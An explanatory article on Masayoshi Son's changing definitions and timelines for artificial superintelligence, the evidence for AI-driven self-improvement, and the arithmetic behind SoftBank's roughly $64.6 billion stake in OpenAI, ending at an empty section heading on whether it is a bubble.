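# Masayoshi Son's forecasts of artificial superintelligence and SoftBank's partnership with OpenAI

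## What Son means by artificial superintelligence

Masayoshi Son, born in 1957, is a Japanese entrepreneur and investor who founded SoftBank Group in 1981 and is still its chairman and chief executive. SoftBank began as a distributor of packaged software, moved into broadband and mobile telephony, and then became an investment holding company. Its value now lies mostly in its stakes in other businesses, including the British chip designer Arm, which it acquired in 2016, and SoftBank Corp., its Japanese telecoms subsidiary. Son is known for very large bets with very uneven results. He put $20 million into the Chinese online retailer Alibaba around 2000, and by 2018 SoftBank's stake, with later additions, was worth more than $100 billion. He also lost billions on WeWork, which rents out office space.

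Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far beyond human intelligence. Son has called it the purpose of his life, and he presents SoftBank Group's stake in OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, as a route to it. SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI and holds about 13% of the company.

### The definitions and how they moved

Son usually contrasts ASI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. He explains the difference most fully in *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (Son, 2024), a message to shareholders signed on 21 June 2024. He writes that AGI will "only be as great as any human genius" and that, as long as it stays within human norms, it will not dramatically change daily life or society's rules. He calls ASI "completely different". In his account,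 many AGI models form a network and stimulate one another, which speeds up their evolution until the result is 10,000 times more intelligent than people. He illustrates the difference with his own parents' illnesses. His father had died of cancer the year before, and his mother had suffered a stroke. Son writes that AGI might struggle with such diseases because it "simply substitutes human intelligence", while ASI could "surely" find ways to prevent them.

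A year later, Son no longer gave a number. In a signed message published by SoftBank Group in June 2025, he described ASI only as AI that "surpasses the human brain", and added that intelligence was not enough without compassion and kindness. Son (2026), in *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, made this part of the concept by saying that ASI must be "guided by wisdom", which he explained as working in harmony with human reason and morality. He again gave no multiple. Read strictly, the 2026 wording excludes a machine that is far more intelligent than everyone alive but indifferent to them.

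Son's definition of AGI has changed much more than his definition of ASI. In October 2023, at SoftBank World, the company's conference for business customers, he said AGI would be ten times more intelligent than the sum of all human intelligence (Bridge, *SoftBank CEO Son says artificial general intelligence will come within 10 years*, Reuters). By the shareholders' meeting of June 2024, Quartz reported, AGI was one to ten times smarter than humans. If intelligence can be added up at all, AGI had gone from the equivalent of about 80 billion people, ten times the world's population, to that of ten people at most. SoftBank Corp.'s descriptions also varied. Its news editors called AGI "human-like" in *How AGI Differs from Traditional AI* (2023), but in October 2024 its president, Junichi Miyakawa, was still describing AGI as "10 times the intelligence of humanity" (SoftBank, 2024).

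The baseline for the 10,000-fold ASI figure is also unclear. In his message for SoftBank Group's (2023) annual report, Son expected AI to reach "at least 10,000 times the sum of human intelligence". In 2024 he wrote of "human wisdom" in one place and "humans" in another, either of which could mean one person or everybody. Daniel (2024) took the comparison to be with the most intelligent person on the planet. The multiple is the same in each version, but the baseline may differ by a factor of billions.

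Son has also kept using the figure in speech, telling South Korea's president in December 2025 that ASI would be "10,000 times smarter than us". When an interviewer on a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone asked him about the number in autumn 2026, he instead said a thousand times, however one defined it, according to a Chinese-language account, Wallstreetcn's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*. In June 2026, he had described ASI without a number, with Quartz (2026) quoting him as saying that a model generates the next model and the outcome is "exponentially smarter than all of us". This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. It is a different mechanism from a network of AGI models stimulating one another.

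### Where the 10,000 comes from

At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in February 2017, Son predicted that within three decades a single computer chip would have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000 (The Japan Times, 2017). Six years later, he used 10,000 as a multiple instead of a test score. Fortune (2017) noted that he compared the chip's score with a human average of 100, which makes it 100 times the average, but *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported the same speech as promising 1,000 times the average. IQ scores do not support such ratios, because the tests rank people against one another, with the average fixed at 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70, and a score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the mean, where there are no people to compare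 it with.

Son based the score on a comparison between the neurons in a brain and the transistors on a chip, Futurism explained, treating both as switches that are either on or off. The comparison goes back at least to 2010 and *SoftBank's Next 30-Year Vision*, a long-range plan that SoftBank Group still posts. There Son put the human cerebrum at 30 billion cells, expected a chip to pass that number of transistors in 2018, and calculated that a century later a chip would have 100 quintillion times as many transistors as a brain has cells. Doubling every eighteen months for a hundred years gives that multiple.

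Futurism objected that most estimates put the number of neurons in the brain at 86 billion. Son answered that the exact count hardly matters, since it has stayed the same for thousands of years while the chip will improve a millionfold in thirty years. His arithmetic is right, because at his rate of doubling, an error of that size would delay his forecast by a little over two years. But his answer also undermines the use of neuron counts as a measure of what a mind can do, since people went from bronze tools to microchips over those same thousands of years without any new neurons.

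The later multiple might be a similar extrapolation. A quantity that doubles every eighteen months grows about 10,000-fold in twenty years, the time Son allowed for ASI in October 2023. But he had attached the same factor to "a few decades" earlier that year, and he attached it to about ten years in June 2024. A factor calculated from a growth rate would have changed with the timescale. None of his signed messages from 2023 to 2026 contains a derivation of the figure.

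The other possible origin of the 10,000 figure is a comparison with goldfish. *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (RTÉ) reports that in the Seoul conversation of December 2025, Son said "the difference is 10,000 times" between the human brain and the goldfish's, and that people would become the fish. He did not say what he was counting. If it was neurons, a goldfish would need 8.6 million of them based on the usual human figure, or three million based on Son's own, and either is conceivable for a small fish. But the goldfish is a doubtful origin, because Son seems to have matched it later to a number he already had. He used 10,000 in the 2023 annual report, and when he asked an audience that October "Do you want to be a goldfish?", he was mocking people who avoid AI, according to *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023).

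In his keynote at SoftBank World in October 2024, Son repeated that ASI would be 10,000 times more powerful than human intelligence, according to Benzinga's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son Predicts Artificial Superintelligence Within A Decade*. It is unclear whether he also set out stages between AGI and ASI, since SoftBank Group's *Masayoshi Son's Keynote in SoftBank World 2024* (2024) does not include the text of the talk. The signed messages do not describe any such stages.

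### What could be 10,000 times greater

The figure is only emphasis unless some quantity is 10,000 times larger in the machine than in a person. Speed is the easiest such quantity to measure. A mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a human one would do a year of thinking in 53 minutes. But it would reach only the conclusions the slower mind would have reached with more time, and it would wait as long as anyone else for a crop to grow or a drug trial to finish.

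Another possibility is that the factor of 10,000 could refer to numbers, such as 10,000 copies of one competent researcher. If the job is to test 10,000 chemical compounds, the copies can finish in the time one researcher needs to test a single compound, which is 10,000 times as fast. But most research also has steps that must be done in sequence. If those make up 5% of the work, the gain is only about 20 times, or 1/(0.05 + 0.95/10,000), according to a formula known in computer science as Amdahl's law.

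The copies would all fail at a problem that needs an idea this researcher would never have. If 10,000 people each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of having the idea, the probability that at least one of them would have it is about 63%. But the copies are not independent, because they share the same training and blind spots, so if the original has no chance of having the idea, neither does the group. A single mind that does have the idea would outperform all of them, but we cannot say how many times smarter it is, because the ratio of solutions is one to zero on this problem, which is undefined, and one to one on problems that both can solve.

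In a July explainer, SoftBank (2024) described ASI as able to solve scientific and mathematical problems "that humans have been unable to crack". That suggests measuring intelligence by counting solvable problems, which is probably closest to what most people mean by a superior mind. But the ratio of machine to human intelligence then depends on which problems are on the list. If people can solve half of them, no machine can do more than twice as well. A factor of 10,000 requires a list on which people solve at most one problem in 10,000, which anyone could compile.

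Son's 2024 definition shifts between the second meaning and the third. A network of 10,000 AGI models, each as good as a genius, is 10,000 times a genius by headcount. But the results he expects from it, such as preventing diseases that AGI cannot, call for ideas that the individual models lack. Those ideas would have to come from the way the models "stimulate" each other, which he did not explain. The hope has some basis, since human science is a network of this kind and has produced things that no single member could have. That comparison gives no reason to expect a multiple of 10,000 in particular, and Son uses the number loosely elsewhere in the same message. He suggests that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level, which would require accidents to fall in proportion to intelligence. In 2026 he did describe a process that could raise quality as well as quantity,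 in which each model builds a better one, and this account does not depend on the multiple.

### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI defines both terms by what a system can do. Its 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People can argue about which work counts and how much supervision "autonomous" allows, but they can at least test the definition one occupation at a time. A system that met it would be far more disruptive than the AGI Son described in 2024, which he forecast would not dramatically change how people live.

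OpenAI's main texts on superintelligence date from 2023. In a May post on how to govern it, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations. In July, OpenAI announced a research programme on controlling such systems and said it used the term "superintelligence" to stress a much higher level of capability than AGI.

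A corporation is a rough unit, but accountants can measure its output. It is also a far lower bar than some of Son's. The largest companies employ hundreds of thousands of people, or a couple of million, whereas 10,000 times the sum of human intelligence would be equivalent to 80 trillion people. OpenAI could therefore announce superintelligence by its own standard while ASI in Son's 2023 sense was still far off.

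### The life's mission

Son traces his devotion to ASI to a personal crisis in the autumn of 2022, when SoftBank's fund business was heading for a second year of record losses and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. He gave an early account about eight months later, at the June 2023 shareholders' meeting. He said that he had wept for days in October because his career felt empty, and had come out of it wanting to be "an architect, to design the future of humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Billionaire VC Masayoshi Son says ChatGPT moves him to tears*). He told much the same story in SoftBank Group's 2023 annual report, where he claimed about 630 inventions since the crisis, most of them related to superintelligent AI. At that point his mission was still the broad one of designing humanity's future.

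A year later, Son described his purpose more narrowly, telling shareholders in June 2024, "This is what I was born to do, to realize ASI." He called his earlier investments a "warm-up", according to Daniel. In a signed message that month, he presented the mission of realising ASI as following directly from his crisis of 2022. He has held to the view since. In an October interview summarised in nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), he ranked Alibaba, Yahoo, Arm and the Vision Fund, his technology investment fund, as minor beside what AI will bring. The 2024 declaration was recorded the day he made it, but the only evidence for the crisis is his own account, and he linked it to ASI only in the later telling.

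He has also traced the idea back much further. In the 2025 message from SoftBank Group, he wrote that in January 1975, aged 17 and living in San Francisco, he saw a magazine photograph of a microcomputer chip and could not stop crying. He cut the picture out, carried it with him and slept with it under his pillow. From that moment, he wrote, he felt certain that an intelligence beyond humanity's own would one day emerge. He gave Blackstone's podcast a similar account in 2026. Because both accounts come from Son himself, half a century after the event, they are weak evidence of what he thought about superintelligence as a teenager, though they are fair evidence of how he now understands his life.

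The "brain computer" of 2010 has better support. A CNN report from soon afterwards mentions it by name and describes SoftBank as expecting computers to eventually beat their makers in practically every facet of life. Son wrote in 2026 that the brain computer "is precisely what is now called ASI". The two are similar, since the brain computer was to teach and program itself, and Son already wanted it to have feelings such as kindness and love. But his later account differs from the 2010 plan in two details. In the plan, as SoftBank Group now posts it, "wisdom" means the algorithms that a computer writes for itself, whereas in 2026 it means moral judgement. Son also now presents the brain computer as part of a thirty-year vision coming true, but the posted text puts it in the section on the world 300 years ahead, while the thirty-year section is about things like a handset that stores 500 billion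 songs.

Most recently, Son changed his life plan. By his own account, he drew up a fifty-year plan at 19 that ended with handing the business to a successor in his sixties. Consistent with that plan, he announced a school in 2010, SoftBank Academia, to train possible successors. In June 2026, aged 68, he told shareholders that he had become "more greedy" and would pursue superintelligence in his seventies, according to Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*. In the message he signed that month, he gave himself another ten or fifteen years.

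## When Son expects superintelligence, and why

Son now expects superintelligence 19 years earlier than he did in 2017, and 15 years of that shift have come since October 2023. In 2017 he did not yet speak of ASI. He first put dates on AGI and ASI at SoftBank World in October 2023. Reuters reported from the conference that he thought he was the only person who expected AGI within a decade. Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive, said at the same conference that he expected AGI in his lifetime.

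Eight months later Son shortened both forecasts (Robson, 2024, *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*). In October 2024 he again shortened his AGI forecast, to two or three years, and told a conference in Riyadh that ASI would exist by 2035 (Bridge, *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*). At the June 2025 shareholders' meeting he still spoke of ten years (Tomás, 2025, *SoftBank aims to lead artificial super intelligence era*). His latest forecast comes from a CNBC interview, which Quartz summarised.

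| Forecast made | AGI | ASI | Latest year implied for ASI | Report from the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | no date | computers smarter than people within 30 years | 2047 | Pressman |
| October 2023 | within 10 years (2033) | in 20 years | 2043 | Reuters |
| June 2024 | in 3 to 5 years (2027–29) | in 10 years | 2034 | Robson |
| October 2024 | in 2 to 3 years (2026–27) | by 2035 | 2035 | Bridge, for ASI |
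| June 2025 | no date | SoftBank to lead the ASI era within 10 years | 2035 | Tomás |
| June 2026 | no date | within 2 years | 2028 | Quartz |

Son has moved his forecast date for ASI earlier, whereas AI forecasts are often pushed back as their dates approach. Between October 2023 and June 2026, his expected wait for ASI fell from twenty years to two. None of his ASI dates has arrived yet. The window for his October 2024 forecast of AGI opened in October 2026 and closes a year later, but whether that forecast proves correct will depend on which of his definitions of AGI one applies.

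### The revision of June 2026

Son spoke to CNBC in Paris on 1 June 2026, the day after SoftBank announced a €75 billion investment in French AI infrastructure, according to the Miami Herald's *SoftBank CEO says AI still a good stock-market bet for 2026*. He said that when he forecast ten years in 2024, he was "trying to be conservative because people get shocked", and that his private estimate was four years (Griffin, 2026, *AI is designing OpenAI's next AI model*). Four years from 2024 is 2028, the same year as his 2026 forecast of two years. By his account, then, he brought his public forecast forward by six years without changing his private estimate.

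If that is right, we cannot infer what he believed from his public forecasts of 2024 and 2025. "By 2035" is compatible with 2028, so he did not say anything false. But nobody in the Riyadh audience could have guessed that he meant seven years earlier, and the shareholders he told in June 2025 to expect ASI in about ten years did not know that he expected it in about three. His AGI dates also become harder to interpret. In June 2024 he publicly expected AGI between 2027 and 2029. If he privately expected ASI in 2028, either he had also given a later date for AGI than he believed, or he thought the two would arrive at about the same time. Arriving together would leave little of the contrast he drew that month between an AGI that hardly changes daily life and an ASI that changes everything.

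The admission also makes the new forecast less reliable. Son has adjusted a date to suit his audience once and may do it again, in either direction, and he now has a financial interest in early dates. His listeners cannot correct for this, because he disclosed the 2024 adjustment only two years later.

Son may also be misremembering. He is the only source for the four-year figure, and his reason for withholding it is not very convincing, since at the same 2024 meeting he told shareholders that he was born to bring about a machine 10,000 times smarter than people. Perhaps he moved his date from 2034 to 2028 as the models improved. That would be better forecasting than his own account, in which he kept the same date despite two years of progress and the news that a model was designing OpenAI's next model, which he presented as a sign that superintelligence was near.

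It is also unclear what he expects in 2028. In the same interview he said that in the next couple of years AI would be smarter than humans in around 70% to 80% of subjects, and that in those it "may be 10 times smarter than average people", according to Griffin. He described AGI in similar terms in June 2024, when Quartz reported that he expected it in three to five years, a range centred on 2028. He may therefore be making the same forecast for about the same date, but calling it superintelligence instead of AGI. However, a profile in CEOInterviews' *Masayoshi Son on AI impact* applies the full factor of 10,000 to the two-year forecast, though the profile is a compilation and may have combined an old definition with a new date.

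Three weeks after the interview, at the shareholders' meeting of 24 June, Son asked for another 10 or 15 years to pursue ASI (The Next Web, 2026, *SoftBank's Son says calling AI a bubble is 'an insult'*), or until some time between 2036 and 2041. He could mean that ASI will exist in 2028 and that SoftBank will need the remaining years to build the data centres, chips and robots around it. The following month he forecast that AI will need $5 trillion of investment a year by 2040 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*), which fits that reading. When a shareholder asked about Elon Musk's plan for data centres in orbit, Son said that the next few years matter "far more" than what might happen in a decade or so (Fortune, 2026), which also fits.

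Son's financial target is harder to reconcile with his 2028 forecast. According to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026), he wants SoftBank's net asset value, its holdings minus its net debt, to grow from 74 trillion yen to 1 quadrillion yen by 2042, or about 18% a year. It grew 25-fold over the previous 16 years, or about 22% a year. Large companies tend to grow more slowly than small ones, but Son is targeting slightly slower growth even though he expects that in two years a machine will be far smarter than everyone alive. Quartr also reports that he described ASI at the meeting as something to realise "in the next decade".

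### The argument from self-improvement

Son's reason for expecting superintelligence soon is that AI has begun to design AI. The idea is sixty years old. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) traces it to a computing pioneer (the mathematician I. J. Good) who predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. Son's version has four steps:

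1. A model is designing OpenAI's next model, and the same will happen at the other major developers.
2. Engineers will no longer be smart enough to design the next model themselves.
3. Each model will generate a better one.
4. The result, within two years, is superintelligence.

Son based his claim that a model is already designing OpenAI's next one on what Altman and OpenAI's engineers had told him. When CNBC asked OpenAI, a spokesperson declined to discuss unreleased models and pointed to ways the company was already using AI in development. The main example was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026 that OpenAI called its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) says staff used early versions to monitor and debug the training run, analyse test results, fix the software around the model, and adjust the number of chips as traffic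 rose and fell. These tasks are part of making a model, but people had decided what sort of model to make. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) said headlines claiming that Codex had built itself were overstated, and compared the work to what other software companies were already using such tools for.

The day after Son's interview, OpenAI wrote of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. The document, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is a proposal for federal legislation and contains no measurements, though news reports called it a research paper. The proposal uses the term loosely, for a situation in which "AI development is itself accelerated by AI", a definition that a good debugging tool would meet. That same week, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defined the term much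 more strictly. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, it means a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, not one that speeds up research while people choose its goals. Anthropic said that AI had not reached that point. Son's argument depends on recursive self-improvement in this strict sense, though what he heard at OpenAI may well have been true in the loose one.

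Better evidence came in September, three months after Son described a model designing its successor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents produced, and people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

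His claim that engineers will fall behind has stronger support. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it has the model speed up code that trains a small AI system. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. But Anthropic sets the goal in that test. To study judgement, it took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and had Mythos Preview propose a next step. A second Claude model rated the proposal better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time.

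Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, while ideas on the level of the Transformer, the design behind current models, arrive years apart. If so, models could take over most of the engineers' work long before they matched the engineers' best judgement.

Even if each model builds a better one, the exponential growth Son expects requires the percentage gains to hold up as the easy improvements run out. If the first self-designed model is twice as capable as its predecessor, the next improves by 50%, the one after by 25%, and the gains keep halving, then every model beats the last but none becomes five times as capable as the model that began the series. So far the gains have held up. According to Anthropic, the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months, compared with every seven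 previously. But Anthropic has also found that human review of code has become a bottleneck now that writing it is so fast, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate, and perhaps computing power, to limit progress more as other obstacles shrink.

The two-year deadline is the weakest part of the argument. Going from human level in June 2026 to 10,000 times human level in June 2028 would take just over 13 doublings, or one every 55 days. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of 64 in that time. Task length is a poor proxy for intelligence, so this comparison only gives a sense of the speed required. Son also mentioned "10 times smarter", which would require a doubling only about every seven months.

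The process also has to start early enough. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, three months before Son's deadline. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he saw a better than 60% chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Clark is about as bullish as anyone Son could cite, yet the event he describes would only begin the process, and Son expects that process to have produced superintelligence six months before Clark's date.

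Specialists also disagree about what would happen next. METR (2025), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The respondents disagreed significantly about whether automating AI research would speed up progress dramatically. Anthropic thinks the most likely path is that people keep setting the direction of research while AI does most of the rest.

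### What other forecasters expect

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates than Son's for a lower milestone, AGI. In April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters when most of them would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming that it does happen by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Son expects AI far beyond human intelligence 22 years before the experts' median date for AGI.

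Part of the difference comes from the word "every". A system could outperform all living mathematicians and still fail the institute's test because it is mediocre at running a sales team. The AI Son describes, which is ahead in 70% to 80% of subjects, would also fail.

The panel's dates deserve some discounting, because similar forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI had already done so when the Institute wrote. In spring 2026, the panel's experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

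The heads of AI companies are closer to Son, though they too have a stake in short timelines. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) noted in their report of the panel's first results that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of these leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI will beat people "in almost everything" by 2027 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Altman said in 2025 that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models that could do things people cannot. He added that AI would feel to him like superintelligence once it could make scientific discoveries that humans could not make on their own, a far lower bar than Son's, and he thought this would become very plausible within a couple of years.

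Some critics doubt Son more than they doubt the technology. Reuters observed in 2023 that events had largely borne out his predictions about the mobile internet but not those about the Internet of Things, and The Next Web judged him spectacularly right and spectacularly wrong about equally often. That is a good reason not to take a date on his word, but it says little about whether this one is wrong. Others object to the subject itself, like the computer scientist Cal Newport, who questioned the attention that superintelligence gets in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*

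Progress in 2026 has weakened several of these doubts. In 2023, Son thought he was isolated in expecting AGI by 2033, but he no longer looks it. It has also become harder to argue that AI cannot do original research, because Anthropic's agents, given an open problem in AI safety, designed every experiment themselves and got much further than two human researchers had. Comparing OpenAI's coding agents with ordinary business software was reasonable in February but out of date by September. The doubt about who directs the research has held up best. OpenAI wrote in the September post that announced the research intern that people still set its priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

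## How the forecast justifies the OpenAI alliance

When Son told shareholders in June 2024 that he was born to realise ASI, SoftBank had no stake in OpenAI. In the message he signed that month, he called Arm the foundation of ASI and did not mention OpenAI. By March 2025, SoftBank had agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI and planned to pass $10 billion of that on to other investors.

SoftBank justified the deal with the forecast. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) starts from the company's mission to realise ASI, calls AGI "a key milestone" towards it, and describes OpenAI as the partner "closest" to AGI. Three months later, in a message SoftBank Group published in June 2025, Son wrote "I am going all in" and called Arm and OpenAI "the two essential engines" of his plan to make SoftBank the leading ASI platform provider. By platform provider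 he meant a company at the core of a new industry, as Google and Microsoft are in the digital one.

By June 2026, OpenAI had become one part of a larger plan. Son's *CEO Message* (2026) compares ASI to the board game Othello, in which a player who takes the four corners can quickly turn the game. His corners are AI models, semiconductors, data centres with their power supply, and robots. OpenAI is the "key partner" for models, and Arm covers semiconductors. SoftBank has announced a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio and a 5-gigawatt one in France, and for robots it has agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss engineering company ABB. A disc in an Othello corner cannot be flipped, but SoftBank's position in AI models is less secure, because a competitor can overtake OpenAI and SoftBank owns only about 13% of the company.

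### The investments

SoftBank first invested $500 million in OpenAI in autumn 2024 and had invested $2.2 billion by March 2025. It completed its 2025 commitment that December, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), and agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion. It paid the last instalment on 1 October, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), citing SoftBank's results.

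| Date | Payment | Total so far | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 to March 2025 | $2.2bn | $2.2bn | not stated |
| April 2025 | $7.5bn | $9.7bn | not stated |
| December 2025 | $22.5bn | $34.6bn (as of February 2026) | about 11% |
| April 2026 | $10bn | $44.6bn | not stated |
| July 2026 | $10bn | $54.6bn | not stated |
| October 2026 | $10bn | $64.6bn | about 13% |

The payments up to December 2025 add up to $32.2 billion, so the February total includes another $2.4 billion that SoftBank invested separately.

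The 2025 deal valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money and the 2026 deal at $730 billion. SoftBank counts such increases as profit each quarter. In the six months to September 2025, it made a record net profit of 2.9 trillion yen, and its investment return from OpenAI was 2.2 trillion yen, according to Adnkronos' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). The OpenAI gains are on paper, based on prices set in funding rounds where SoftBank was one of the biggest buyers. Other investors also accepted the price in the 2025 round, putting in $11 billion, $1 billion more than planned.

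The official reason for investing has also become more ordinary. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) says the investment is meant to support OpenAI's continued growth, and it mentions ASI only in a comment from Son.

### Whether OpenAI talks about ASI

In that comment, Son said the investment would advance "our own ASI strategy", while Altman's accompanying comment was about maximising "the benefits of AI". Two months earlier, Son had used OpenAI's vocabulary, saying he was aligned with its vision of AGI that benefits all of humanity, while Altman spoke of "advanced intelligence".

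The joint projects follow the same pattern. Stargate is a plan to build $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States, which SoftBank and OpenAI lead with Oracle, an American cloud and database company (Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank lifts OpenAI stake to 11% with US$41bil investment*). The partners spoke of AGI when they launched it in January 2025. The following month, SoftBank and OpenAI announced Cristal intelligence as "Advanced Enterprise AI". It is now the business of their joint venture, SB OAI Japan. Son planned to install it first in 2,500 of the group's own systems, for tasks such as payroll and inventory, and then sell it to other Japanese companies. The June 2026 event in Tokyo with OpenAI's Mark Chen was also for business customers, and SoftBank Corp.'s notice for it, *Special Event for Enterprises* (2026), does not mention ASI.

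OpenAI has written about superintelligence since 2023 and does not reject the idea, but these deals do not commit it to Son's definition or his dates. A company that wants to automate its payroll does not need to accept either one.

### What the stake gives SoftBank

SoftBank holds preferred shares in OpenAI, which under the 2025 terms carry a "1x liquidation preference". If OpenAI were sold or closed down, SoftBank would be entitled to its money back before ordinary shareholders received anything. If OpenAI goes public, the shares become ordinary ones and lose this protection. When SoftBank announced the 2025 and 2026 deals, it gave the price, the dates and the type of share, but did not mention a board seat or special voting rights.

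The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, not SoftBank, controls OpenAI through its power to appoint and remove directors. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. At the time, the foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%.

SoftBank's shares in OpenAI don't give it control over when the company goes public. SoftBank hoped to get cash from a stock-market listing of OpenAI as early as September 2026, according to Gulf Times' *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026). Altman then ruled out a listing that year because of safety concerns about AI. By contrast, SoftBank could choose when to list Arm, which it took public in 2023 while keeping about 90% of the company.

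### The arithmetic

In the June 2025 message, Son wrote that in ten years a small number of ASI leaders would generate value equal to at least 5% of global GDP, or around 1,300 trillion yen, at profit margins approaching 50%. At the message's exchange rate of 144.80 yen to the dollar, that is about $9 trillion of value and nearly $4.5 trillion of profit a year.

He had estimated the cost eight months earlier in Riyadh. Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in 'Super-AI' isn't that much, says SoftBank CEO* reported that he wanted $9 trillion of investment, 200 million graphics chips and 400 gigawatts of power. That is a believable $45,000 per chip, including the buildings and the power supply. Some reports printed $900 trillion, but that would be $4.5 million per chip and about eight times the world's annual output.

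On these figures, the companies would earn back the outlay in two years. Techzine also reported that Son expected a trillion dollars of annual profit, mostly for four companies. If he meant a trillion in total, they would need nine years. He more likely meant a trillion each, since four trillion is close to the profit implied by his 2025 message.

If 1,300 trillion yen is 5% of the world economy in 2035, that economy will be worth about $180 trillion. It was worth about $111 trillion in 2024, so Son was assuming growth of roughly 4.5% a year, including inflation, which is close to the average of the previous two decades. He therefore assumed no economic boom, which is odd given that he expected a machine 10,000 times smarter than people by the same date. The same calculation would work for a very useful and profitable technology that fell short of superintelligence.

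The result depends mainly on the 50% margin. If ten companies sold equally good machine researchers, they would undercut one another until the price was not far above the cost of running the chips, and most of the value would go to their customers. At a margin of 10%, yearly profit would be $0.9 trillion instead of $4.5 trillion, and earning back $9 trillion would take ten years, by which time most of the chips would need replacing.

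Son justifies the high margin by arguing that platform companies become more profitable as they grow. That has been true of Google and Microsoft, but it is less clear for AI models. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, the big cloud companies and low-cost Chinese laboratories (AsiaOne, *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet*, 2026). Recursive self-improvement might be a better argument, because a model that improved itself faster than its competitors could make a small lead permanent. But Son expects the other major developers' models to design their successors too, and he has not explained why OpenAI's would stay ahead.

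If Son is right about everything, SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is very cheap. SoftBank's share of the profit would be about $146 billion a year if OpenAI were one of four equal winners and SoftBank kept its 13%. That is more than twice what SoftBank paid for the shares. Even a one-in-ten chance of that outcome would be worth about $15 billion a year. At a 10% profit margin, SoftBank's share would be $29 billion a year if OpenAI won, and a one-in-ten chance of winning would be worth only about $3 billion a year.

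Son raised his figures again in July 2026. Alongside his forecast of almost $5 trillion of investment a year, he told executives in Tokyo that AI-related industries would replace about 20% of world GDP by 2040 (Ono, 2026, *Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward*). Two years of that investment would exceed the total he gave in Riyadh. If the world economy kept growing at 4.5%, 20% of it would be about $45 trillion in 2040. We cannot apply the 50% margin to all of that, because "AI-related industries" presumably includes power stations and building firms, which never earn so much. And if AI replaces a fifth of GDP, as he put it, much of its revenue will come from existing businesses rather than new growth.

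### Whether it is a bubble

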